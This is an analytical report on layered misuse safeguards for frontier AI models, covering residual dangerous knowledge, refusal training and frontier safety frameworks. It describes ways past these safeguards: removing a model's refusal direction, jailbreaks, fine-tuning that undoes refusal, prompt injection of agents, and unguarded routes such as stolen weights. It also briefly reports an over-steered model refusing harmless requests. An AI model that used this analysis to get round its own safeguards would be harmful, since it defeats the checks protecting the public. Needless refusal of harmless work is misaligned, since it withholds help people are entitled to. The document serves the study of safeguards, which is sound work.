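# How much protection layered behavioral safeguards give when dangerous knowledge stays in an AI model

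## Dangerous knowledge in the weights and the layers placed around it

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure runs the model over an enormous amount of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of that text. The model's abilities in chemistry, law and French all come from the same weights, and no separate file holds any one subject. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

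Some of what a model learns this way is dangerous and hard to separate from what makes the model useful. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's June launch post for the two models, describes a test on viruses that carry gene therapies. Models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Anthropic's models beat specialized protein software, although the company had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic added that the same skill could help a malicious person design a dangerous virus.

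Developers mostly handle this kind of knowledge with behavioral safeguards, which change or block what a model says or does but leave its knowledge in place. The most familiar is refusal training, a further round of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Dangerous information or skill that remains in the model afterwards is called residual knowledge.

### Refusal without ignorance

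Developers' own safety tests provide the clearest evidence that dangerous knowledge remains in a model. Testing a model that refuses dangerous questions reveals little about how much it could contribute to a weapon, so developers also test a "helpful-only" version without the harmlessness safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the safety document released with the models, describes two such trials. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model on a scenario about a novel chemical agent, while three others had only the internet. In the other, five teams of three people planned a catastrophic biological scenario.

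Both tested for uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a given harm compared with their other means. Anthropic reports significant uplift for the chemists over the internet-only group. The biology teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, though all their plans had critical gaps. The groups were too small to determine the size of the effect, but the results are enough to establish that the model could give weapons-relevant help without the safeguards. Anthropic now treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons, though it acknowledges that it cannot be fully confident of this.

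A helpful-only version shows that ordinary training puts the knowledge in, but it does not quite show that the knowledge remains after refusal training, because the helpful-only version and the released model have different weights. Anthropic did not compare the two directly and only expects their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. Showing that the knowledge remains requires a finished model that refuses, and some way to find out what it still knows despite refusing.

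Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 openly available chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion weights. While a model processes a request, its internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, which researchers search for patterns, or features, that go along with a concept or a behavior. In each model, the team found a single feature on which refusal depended. With the feature intact, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the team removed it, the models refused far less often and produced harmful answers, while their other abilities changed very little. When the team artificially strengthened it, models refused harmless requests, and one declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

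The models learned no new facts between refusing and answering, so they must already have had the knowledge their answers drew on. The result is limited because the requests covered harm in general (one published example is a request for a defamatory article), and the scoring measured whether an answer was harmful, which is a much lower bar than whether it would help anyone build a weapon. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The case for residual knowledge needs both Anthropic's trials, which are the better evidence that a current model holds knowledge that matters for weapons, and the work of Arditi and colleagues, which is the better evidence that refusal is layered over knowledge and does not erase it.

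Later studies complicate the idea that a single feature controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages that reviews this literature, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that whole families of features can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found in the same year that recognizing a request as harmful and refusing it are separate mechanisms, so a model may still recognize a request as harmful while answering it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and found that each had its own internal signature. In Google's Gemma 2 model, typical pairs of signatures scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening any of the signatures had nearly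 the same effect. The model refused more requests, harmful and harmless alike, and the choice of signature mainly changed how it worded the refusal.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested four models and found that even when refusal relies on several features, losing one is enough to disable it. They call this property "fail-open" and propose a training method to remove it. Until developers do something similar, refusal training looks like weak protection. It stops most people who simply type a harmful question, as the ordinary behavior of the 13 models shows, but it does very little against someone who holds the weights.

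### One model under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a single model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software. Anthropic states in the system card that Fable 5 "has the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. In a footnote to the launch post, Anthropic explains that these safeguards distinguish the two models and are the reason for the two names.

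The new safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for risky requests. When one detects a request about, say, biology, Fable 5 does not answer. In Anthropic's own apps, the request passes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. Software that calls Fable 5 directly gets a block and a stated reason, unless its developer has set up a fallback. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It was no longer certain that this was enough for Fable 5, so at launch it diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. More than 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback, and Anthropic says Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in those sessions.

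Refusal training changes a model's weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights, also share whatever refusal training went into them. The model without refusals is the helpful-only version, not Mythos 5. The two products differ only outside the model, in their classifiers and in the rules about who may have which account. Anthropic also planned to give selected life scientists a version of Fable 5 with the same weights and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place, but without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

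These outer layers have changed a good deal since. On June 12 Anthropic suspended both models after the US government issued an export control directive. They returned at the start of July with a new classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the jailbreak that had prompted the controls "in over 99% of cases". A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests its safeguards should block, and the figure covers only that one technique. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% so that it would catch fewer harmless requests. Work in virology and toxicology remained blocked.

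Anthropic has kept this arrangement since the original pair. Its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, dated September 1, again presents two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, still calls the current versions "the same underlying model" and invites organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for Mythos.

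### The kinds of layer

Each safeguard is a layer, and the safeguards on a given route to the capability form a stack. Five kinds of layer appear repeatedly.

Refusal training is the only safeguard in the weights themselves, so every copy of them includes it, but it is easy to overrate. The protections Anthropic lists as a response to the model's ability with known chemical and biological weapons are real-time classifiers, access controls, a bug bounty and threat intelligence, rapid response to jailbreaks, and security against theft of the weights. The list omits refusal training, which is consistent with the evidence on how little it takes to remove it.

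Classifiers flag or block harmful inputs and outputs. Some are separate models, and others are probes that read the main model's internal activity. A developer can retrain or replace a classifier without touching the main model, so this layer is quick to repair. Classifiers also cause false refusals by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had tuned Fable 5's classifiers to be stricter than ideal, and the August change partly loosened them.

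Log review happens after the model has answered. Staff and automated tools search stored conversations for misuse that no single request reveals, then close accounts or adjust the other layers. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, Anthropic requires all traffic to be kept for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's September threat intelligence report (2026) described operations, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos. Such reports prove that log review catches some people but cannot show how many it misses.

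Access controls determine who may use a model and which safeguards apply to them. Vetting keeps Mythos away from the public, but the users who pass it face fewer layers of safeguards than everyone else, so the protection depends on how well the vetting works.

Weight security is meant to stop anyone from copying the weights off the developer's machines. Classifiers, log review and account checks all run on systems that the developer controls, so they don't protect a stolen copy. In the system card, Anthropic judges that a highly sophisticated state actor making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's unsafeguarded biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic does not currently believe such actors are prioritizing the attempt.

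### Defense in depth

No developer claims that any of these layers is perfect. Developers usually rely on defense in depth, an old principle in engineering and security that combines several imperfect barriers so that the whole system doesn't fail when one of them does. Anthropic reasons this way about Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. It concedes that preventing every universal jailbreak (a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful questions in a domain) is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that the people who read its logs can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

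That plan works best against an attacker who needs a long series of answers. Anthropic said in an earlier report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that its protection is lower where a relatively small amount of guidance would be enough. If a single answer does the damage, log review happens too late to prevent it, so the stack has one fewer effective layer.

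The best-known image of defense in depth is the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, who studied accidents at the University of Manchester. Each barrier is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. With enough slices, that should be rare. Aviation and medicine both use the model, and it fairly describes why layers help at all.

The Swiss cheese picture depends on the holes not lining up. In the standard version they fall at random, so a weak spot in one slice implies nothing about the next. Deliberate misuse undermines this assumption in two ways. An adaptive attacker, who changes approach in response to the defenses, looks for places where the holes line up. Several layers can also inherently share a weakness. Someone who steals the weights bypasses the classifiers, the log review and the account checks in one step, leaving only refusal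 training in the way. Coalson and Hong found a small version of the same problem within refusal training, where several features that looked like separate slices failed together.

The layers matter more because refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights. A person who gets past every layer gets all of that knowledge. A developer's list of five layers therefore doesn't show how safe the model is until someone can say how much protection each layer gives while the knowledge is still there.

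## Listing the layers that frontier safety frameworks count

Most lists of layers come from a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. The developer tests what a model can do with its safeguards off, much as Anthropic did in its trials with chemists and biologists. If the model is too helpful, or the developer can't rule that out, the developer must put a set of protections in place before release. The frameworks differ on which protections they require, and none is very exact about how effective those protections must be.

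### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since 2023. Version 2.2 (May 2025) required AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. ASL-3 combines a security standard, against theft of the model's weights, with a deployment standard, against misuse by people who have access to the model.

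Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 that same month as a precaution. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, so the company could no longer rule out that the model needed ASL-3.

The deployment standard turns on whether Anthropic's measures make it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". To show this, the company had to meet seven criteria:

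- Make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which someone could misuse the model catastrophically.
- Build a series of defensive layers, each meant to catch what got past the ones before.
- Have testers attack the system (red-teaming), and show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe.
- Find and fix breaches quickly enough that they don't meaningfully help an attacker.
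- State in advance what evidence would show that the risk is within the accepted range, and review it regularly.
- Set rules for which trusted users may have fewer safeguards, and show that other controls give equivalent assurance.
- Document how all of this holds when the model runs on a partner's systems.

Only the second criterion is about layers, and it sets no minimum number of them and no maximum miss rate. The red-teaming criterion has no pass mark either. Anthropic explains in a footnote that a principled pass mark would depend on how good its monitoring is and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks. That is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for a day is less useful to an attacker than one that works for a month. But it also lets a strong layer excuse a weak one, and nobody has written down how much weakness a given strength can excuse. Anthropic also concedes there that a system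 may be unable to pass if the developer releases the weights or lets untrusted users retrain the model without moderation.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes six measures the company added to its models' existing refusal training to meet the standard. Real-time classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of content. To train them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses into three classes (prohibited, clearly permissible, and possibly legitimate but related to the threat), then generated artificial examples of each. Log review, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring, can apply slower, stronger classifiers to past traffic. Access controls let some customers who pass a manual check use the model without the real-time classifiers.

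The other three measures deal with jailbreaks as they turn up. A bug bounty pays outside researchers between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak. Threat intelligence contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. After a breach, a rapid-response process adjusts the classifiers, often within one to ten days. Anthropic allows weeks or months to fix flaws that need a new kind of defense.

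Whether these layers count as "robust" depends on the definition, and Anthropic chose a fairly modest one. It argued that nobody can yet make a well-grounded numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe from this kind of misuse. It would therefore identify the most obvious and likely paths by which a model could help someone get such a weapon, and put significant obstacles in them. It rejected definitions that require safeguards to be 100% effective or to block every path. When Anthropic first made the commitment, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak, and it aimed to end that. The closest it came to a numerical standard was an expectation that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would generally be available on at most one day in every five to ten.

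Anthropic can tolerate one day in ten, a seemingly high figure for a weapons safeguard, because it has in mind an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The experts it consulted said making these weapons is slow, prone to failure and full of bottlenecks. Such an attacker would keep losing access partway through the work.

ASL-3 leaves some things out because it is designed around the same attacker. In its announcement, Anthropic said the measures do not aim to stop non-universal jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that are easy to find, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. They also don't address harms unrelated to the four weapon types, and at first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The measures protect less against approaches to a weapon that differ from the ones Anthropic focused on. Anthropic keeps the details of the approaches it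 focused on secret to avoid encouraging attempts, so outsiders can't check how well it chose.

Leaving out non-universal jailbreaks is the most debatable of these choices. The argument for it is that a jailbreak that works on one question is little use for the next, so someone who needs fifty answers will probably give up or get caught. But a person might get a complete plan in a short exchange and then carry it out over months without the model. Anthropic raises this possibility, says it has no confident view of how likely it is, and provisionally sets it aside. The exclusion looks harder to justify now than it did in May 2025, because as models get better at long tasks, a single answer can contain more of the work and an attacker presumably needs fewer answers.

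### From a checklist to an argument

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a rewrite from February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

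For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. The new threshold no longer mentions radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the more ambitious industry recommendation, a developer should make a "strong argument" that neither its products nor theft of the weights would significantly raise the chance of an individual or a small team causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

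Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to satisfy every criterion on the list or restrict deployment and further scaling. Under version 3, it makes a single argument about the outcome, which succeeds or fails as a whole. Anthropic suggests that the argument will probably need restrictions on what the model does "and/or" quick detection of misuse, with a strong case that jailbreaks can't get around them "reliably" and "sustainably". That wording keeps much of the old focus on universal jailbreaks. But a one-off jailbreak that made a catastrophe significantly more likely would now count against the argument, although Anthropic did not design the ASL-3 measures to stop it.

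Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps this approach. In an appendix, Anthropic says it found lists of specific controls "overly rigid" for future capability levels and now prefers to ask what a developer should be able to argue, and about which attackers. Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for the protections on existing models.

The argument is an improvement in one respect, because it must address the total risk from use and theft, so a developer can't succeed merely by having many measures. The drawback is that someone has to judge the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to decide eventually. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six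 months. These reports estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

Reactions to the rewrite focused on this loss of firmness. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting, and worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It concluded that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that he expected some people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. That is true, but outsiders can see when a written criterion changes, and it is much harder for them to notice when an argument gets slightly weaker.

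The versions since February have changed less. In May, Anthropic redefined its higher threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. In Version 3.0, this threshold covered models that could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources cause a catastrophe far beyond COVID-19. It now covers models that can stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to work on weapons with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. At this level, even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

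Some of the five changes in version 3.4 affect who can check the misuse safeguards, though none changes the safeguards themselves. Anthropic must now give the fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance received them. It must also disclose when it has redacted the public version. It may divide external review among several reviewers, as long as each part has at least one reviewer. A report can therefore pass external review without any one reviewer seeing how all its parts fit together, which is a gap if the concern is that several safeguards share a weakness.

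### OpenAI's three claims

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, but OpenAI may soon replace it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version was on the way. In September, OpenAI was still applying the framework, and linking to the 2025 announcement of it, when it classed a model as Critical, its highest level, for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model, Astra, reached that level in cybersecurity.

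In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the lower level, High, when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or could engineer a biological threat without human intervention. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

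OpenAI and Anthropic both measure harm against what a person could do without the latest AI, but OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, while Anthropic's ASL-3 report uses those of 2023. The same model can therefore count as giving more help under one framework than under the other.

OpenAI has no required list of layers. It sorts safeguards by the claim they support, and there are three such claims:

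- Robustness means that malicious users can't get the dangerous capability out of the model.
- Usage monitoring means that if they do, people and automated systems will stop them before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
- Trust-based access means that the people who have the model won't use it for severe harm.

Every plausible path to severe harm has to fall under at least one of these claims. Read literally, that requirement allows a single layer if it is good enough. OpenAI's stated approach goes beyond this minimum, at least in cybersecurity. Security Boulevard's *As Capabilities Advance Quickly OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) quotes the company as saying that it can't rely on any single category of safeguard, such as restricting knowledge or vetting users, and needs defense in depth.

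For each safeguard, OpenAI chooses a measure of how well it works and a threshold it should reach. Suggested measures include how much effort red-teamers need to succeed, how many harmful requests a monitor catches, how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak, and whether a tester can open a certain number of accounts unnoticed. A Safeguards Report then presents the results with an assessment of the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether that risk is low enough, the company's leadership decides, and the board may reverse the decision.

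OpenAI gives no way to judge the safeguards' combined protection from their individual results. Two safeguards could each pass their own threshold and still fail on exactly the same requests, and OpenAI sets no test that would reveal this. It used to test the safeguards together by repeating its capability tests on the model with them switched on, but it now calls that approach flawed. The flaw is probably that a model that refuses requests appears harmless in any test that doesn't try to get past the refusals.

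AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the 2025 version clearly better than the previous one. But it objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework is in substance "not much of a commitment". The objection is fair because "sufficiently minimize" could describe almost any level of remaining risk. The same objection applies nearly as well to Anthropic's phrase "strong argument".

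OpenAI is more explicit than Anthropic about removing knowledge. Under robustness, it lists unlearning (training meant to erase specific knowledge from a model) and filtering dangerous material out of the training data. It puts these methods in the same category as refusal training, although Arditi and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing a capability and training a model to refuse give different kinds of protection, at least against anyone who has the model's weights.

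Removing dangerous knowledge isn't among Anthropic's seven ASL-3 criteria, but it could count earlier, when Anthropic tests helpful-only versions of a model for dangerous capabilities. A model that really lacked the knowledge would score lower and might never reach the ASL-3 threshold. It would then be exempt from the ASL-3 requirements, a much larger benefit than credit for one extra layer.

Both companies may also relax their standards if competitors are careless. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, remain more protective than that developer, and conclude that overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. Anthropic may justify going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. If that reasoning plays a major role, its board and its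 Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must both approve the Risk Report. A stack of safeguards that was inadequate can therefore later count as adequate even though its layers haven't changed.

### Google DeepMind and the EU Code

Google DeepMind organizes its Frontier Safety Framework around the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. In version 3, from September 2025, a model reaches the threshold for weapons if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale. The company then develops safeguards for that model, tests their robustness and writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The framework does not list removing knowledge among its examples of safeguards, which are safety training, monitoring and account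 moderation, detecting and patching jailbreaks, user verification and bug bounties.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories set their own acceptable level of risk. They must add a safety margin for uncertainty, including about whether someone can get around the safeguards. The safeguards must hold up under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. The EU and Google DeepMind may have revised their texts since.

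OpenAI and Anthropic both handle regulatory requirements in documents separate from their own safety frameworks. OpenAI covers its duties under the AI Act in its *Frontier Governance Framework* and keeps the Preparedness Framework for its own approach, which may define catastrophic risk differently. A reader comparing two stacks of safeguards therefore has to check which document each list comes from.

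| Framework | Layers named | Standard of sufficiency | Attacker assumed | Must the developer test joint failure? | Credit for removing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 deployment standard (2025) | Seven criteria, one of them defense in depth; six added measures in practice | Robust to persistent attempts at misuse | People with basic technical training who need long, repeated help | Not by name; red-teamers attack the accessible system | None as a safeguard; could keep a model below the threshold |
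| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | ASL-3 protections as a floor; no fixed list for the future | A strong argument that catastrophe does not become significantly more likely | Individuals and small teams; well-resourced teams for novel weapons | No set test | None named |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Examples under robustness, monitoring and trusted access | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Novices at the High level; experts at Critical | No; it measures each safeguard, then judges the remaining risk | Yes, under robustness |
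| Google DeepMind, version 3 (2025) | Examples only | An adequate safety case | Actors with low to medium resources | Not by name | None named |
| EU Code, safety chapter (2025) | Examples only | Risk acceptable by the signatory's own criteria, with a margin | Malicious actors in general | Not by name; safeguards must withstand attack | Yes, training-data filtering |

The column on joint failure is the weakest in the table. ASL-3 comes closest to addressing it, because a red-teamer who gets a harmful answer out of a working system has beaten every layer that was active at that moment. These results give the number of breaches, but they don't show whether the layers failed for one shared reason or for several separate ones.

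### One system, three layers or seven

The count varies even among Anthropic's own documents, depending on who is counting and for what purpose, and none of the counts is wrong. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic describes a "three-part approach": make universal jailbreaks harder to find, identify the ones that people do find, and use that information to improve the defenses. The safeguards report from the same month lists six measures, or seven with refusal training. An earlier plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its page of policy updates, has "four main layers": access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring classifiers, and jailbreak detection with rapid response.

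Someone making a list can count by component, by the evidence each layer uses, or by the stage at which it acts. Here are the seven measures sorted in all three ways:

| Component | Evidence it uses | Stage at which it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation | During the answer |
| Real-time classifiers | The conversation | During the answer |
| Log review | Stored conversations | After the answer |
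| Access controls | The customer's identity and record | Before the conversation |
| Bug bounty | Reports from paid researchers | Before or after an attack |
| Threat intelligence | Public forums and black markets | Before or after an attack |
| Rapid response | Whatever the other measures turn up | After someone discovers a breach |

Counting each component as a layer gives seven layers. This is the natural way to make an inventory, because each component needs a budget, an owner and a test. But the total is easy to inflate. For example, Anthropic's classifiers check both inputs and outputs, so someone could count them as two layers and reach eight.

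Counting the criteria a developer has met is a worse way to count layers, because the same measure can be counted several times. Anthropic's table matching its measures to the seven ASL-3 criteria lists the bug bounty under four of them, and log review and threat intelligence under three each. Anthropic only meant the table to show that it had covered every criterion.

A component count also includes safeguards that cannot block an individual answer. On the public interface, only refusal training and the real-time classifiers can stop an answer from reaching the user. Log review may catch that user later. The bug bounty, threat intelligence and rapid response are valuable because they reduce how long a jailbreak keeps working, but none of them has a miss rate for an individual request. Access controls in the ASL-3 sense determine who may use the model without the classifiers, so they add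 no layer for a member of the public with an ordinary account.

Counting layers by the evidence they use gives three: the conversation, the customer's identity, and reports from outside. Rapid response has no evidence of its own, so it is not counted. This count is the most useful for anyone who suspects that layers fail together, because it groups the ones that a single trick might defeat. A request that looks like ordinary vaccine research could get past the model, the real-time classifiers and the log review, since all three rely on what the user wrote, but it would not help a stranger pass a check on their employer.

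The evidence count can also understate the protection, because two layers that read the same text may detect different things. Anthropic points out that its log review can outperform its real-time classifiers because it can use more computing power and doesn't have to finish before the user gets an answer. Shared evidence is a reason to suspect shared failures, but we have to measure them to know how many there are.

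Counting by stage instead shows what protection is left once something has gone wrong. Anthropic's three parts are roughly stages: before a jailbreak exists, once someone has found it, and afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out defense in depth across three much longer stages, from research through use inside the company to public release. Much of it concerns models that misbehave on their own, and mostly the last stage is relevant to misuse by the public. A stage count can also hide weakness, since a stage with one weak safeguard counts as much as a stage with three strong ones.

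Anthropic and OpenAI group the same safeguards differently. Anthropic treats real-time classifiers as part of making the system hard to jailbreak, and log review as part of detecting jailbreaks that worked. OpenAI puts automatic blocking of harmful requests under usage monitoring, together with human investigation and account bans. If both companies ran the same classifiers and log review, Anthropic would list them under two parts and OpenAI under one claim.

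The best list for judging protection names each component, the evidence it relies on and when it acts. The total number of components is unimportant. The list also has to specify which users it covers, because customers exempted under ASL-3 work without some or all of the real-time classifiers. For them, one of the two barriers on the public interface is partly or wholly missing. The standard allows this only if vetting, monitoring and other controls give equivalent assurance, and Anthropic has published no measure of equivalence.

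## Matching layers to each route by which the capability can be reached

A member of the public, an exempted customer, a contractor and a thief can all use the same weights, but each reaches the dangerous knowledge by a different route and faces different safeguards. A layer protects only the routes on which it runs, so anyone adding up a developer's layers first has to sort them by route.

The table below matches each route to the layers that can stop or catch an individual. It follows Anthropic's arrangements where the company has disclosed them, but the fine-tuning row describes fine-tuning services in general. The table omits bug bounties, threat intelligence and rapid response because they repair the other layers and don't stop anyone themselves.

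| Route | Refusal training | Real-time classifiers | Log review and account bans | Access controls | Weight security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Yes | Yes, on models with ASL-3 protections | Yes, where the developer keeps logs | Little beyond opening an account | Not relevant |
| Customer fine-tuning | Weakened, perhaps gone | Yes, if the developer hosts the result | Yes, if the developer hosts the result | Depends on who may fine-tune | Not relevant while the developer keeps the weights |
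| Exempted customers | Yes | Partly or wholly off | Yes | Manual vetting | Not relevant |
| Internal and contractor traffic | Usually, but some internal versions refuse less | Off for some internal use, and for contractors until April 2026 | Partial | Checks by the employer or vendor | Limits who can reach the weights themselves |
| Copying a model by training on its outputs | Limits what the copier can collect | Only during collection | Only during collection | Only during collection | Not relevant |
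| Stolen weights | In the copy, but removable | None | None | None | The main barrier before a theft, useless after it |

Protection on the public interface depends on which model an attacker chooses, because the available models have different safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February describes Claude Sonnet 4 as widely used with older, lighter protections that don't include the ASL-3 classifiers. Anthropic judged Sonnet 4 noticeably weaker in biology and chemistry than Claude Opus 4.6, which had the full set of protections. An attacker who switched to the older model would have met fewer barriers but received less help. That is acceptable only while the older model is too weak to matter, so a careful table would have a separate row for each available model.

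Log review also works only if logs are kept. Some customers have had agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their traffic, so this layer was largely missing for them. The 30-day retention rule fixes this for the most capable models. According to the security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's second reason for the rule is that it has seen attackers take over customers' accounts or access keys, and it caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time.

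Fine-tuning lets customers continue a model's training on their own examples, usually to teach it a house style or a specialized task. The same process can undo refusal training, which is also a later round of training. If the developer runs the fine-tuned model on its own machines, the classifiers and logs still work, and staff can screen the customer's examples before training. Anthropic's warning about fine-tuning in the ASL-3 standard accordingly concerned unmoderated access for untrusted users. A developer that offers a moderated service should still count refusal training as weak or absent on this route.

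### Customers without classifiers

For exempted customers, Anthropic checks the organization instead of each request. Its staff review the organization's legitimacy, its compliance with Anthropic's policies, and its information security. The exemption covers only certain classifier actions. Anthropic continues monitoring and reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on if it identifies misuse.

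The security check matters because an outsider could steal a vetted organization's access key. The classifiers are already off for exempted accounts, so the remaining defenses would be refusal training and whatever the log reviewers notice. The same is true if a malicious employee of a respectable laboratory misuses its account.

An exempted customer may run the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. An attacker could hijack the agent by planting instructions in material it reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Anthropic thinks this route is extremely unlikely to give meaningful help with a biological weapon. One of its arguments, as ai.rud.is recounts it, is that hijacked agents would provide free computing for ordinary work, so criminals already have a strong motive to build a system for hijacking them on a large scale, yet no significant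 one seems to exist.

This is decent evidence that large-scale hijacking is hard. It is weaker evidence about someone who wants to build a weapon, because that person doesn't need thousands of agents or a profit. They might need only one poorly protected agent that stays available for long enough.

### Adding up the routes

Suppose a determined attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting enough help through the public interface. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the same attacker finds another route open with no effective layers on it. Both figures are invented. The attacker fails only if both routes fail, so the chance of success is

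1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.01) = 0.01099, or about 1.1%.

The formula assumes the two chances are independent, but this barely affects the total. However they are related, the total is between 1%, the larger chance, and 1.1%, their sum.

Now suppose the developer adds a classifier to the public interface, and it stops nine out of ten of the attacks that used to succeed there. This is an impressive improvement on one route, but it hardly affects the total:

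| Change | Public route | Unguarded route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 1% | 1.10% |
| New classifier stops 90% of the remaining public attacks | 0.01% | 1% | 1.01% |
| Public route becomes perfect | 0% | 1% | 1.00% |
| Developer halves the chance that the other route is open | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.60% |

Halving the chance of failure on an open route reduces the total more than five times as much as the new classifier does. Each good layer on a route multiplies that route's chance of failure by a factor below one, but the chances for different routes add up, and the weakest route accounts for most of the total.

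An average miss rate over all traffic can conceal an unguarded route. Imagine a million harmful requests, of which 999,000 arrive through a public interface whose safeguards miss 0.1% of them, and 1,000 arrive by a route with no safeguards. The public interface lets through 999 and the other route lets through all 1,000, so the overall miss rate is only 0.2%. But that average weights each route by its share of traffic, and an adaptive attacker doesn't choose routes that way. Anyone who knows about the unguarded route will use it every time and face a miss rate of 100%.

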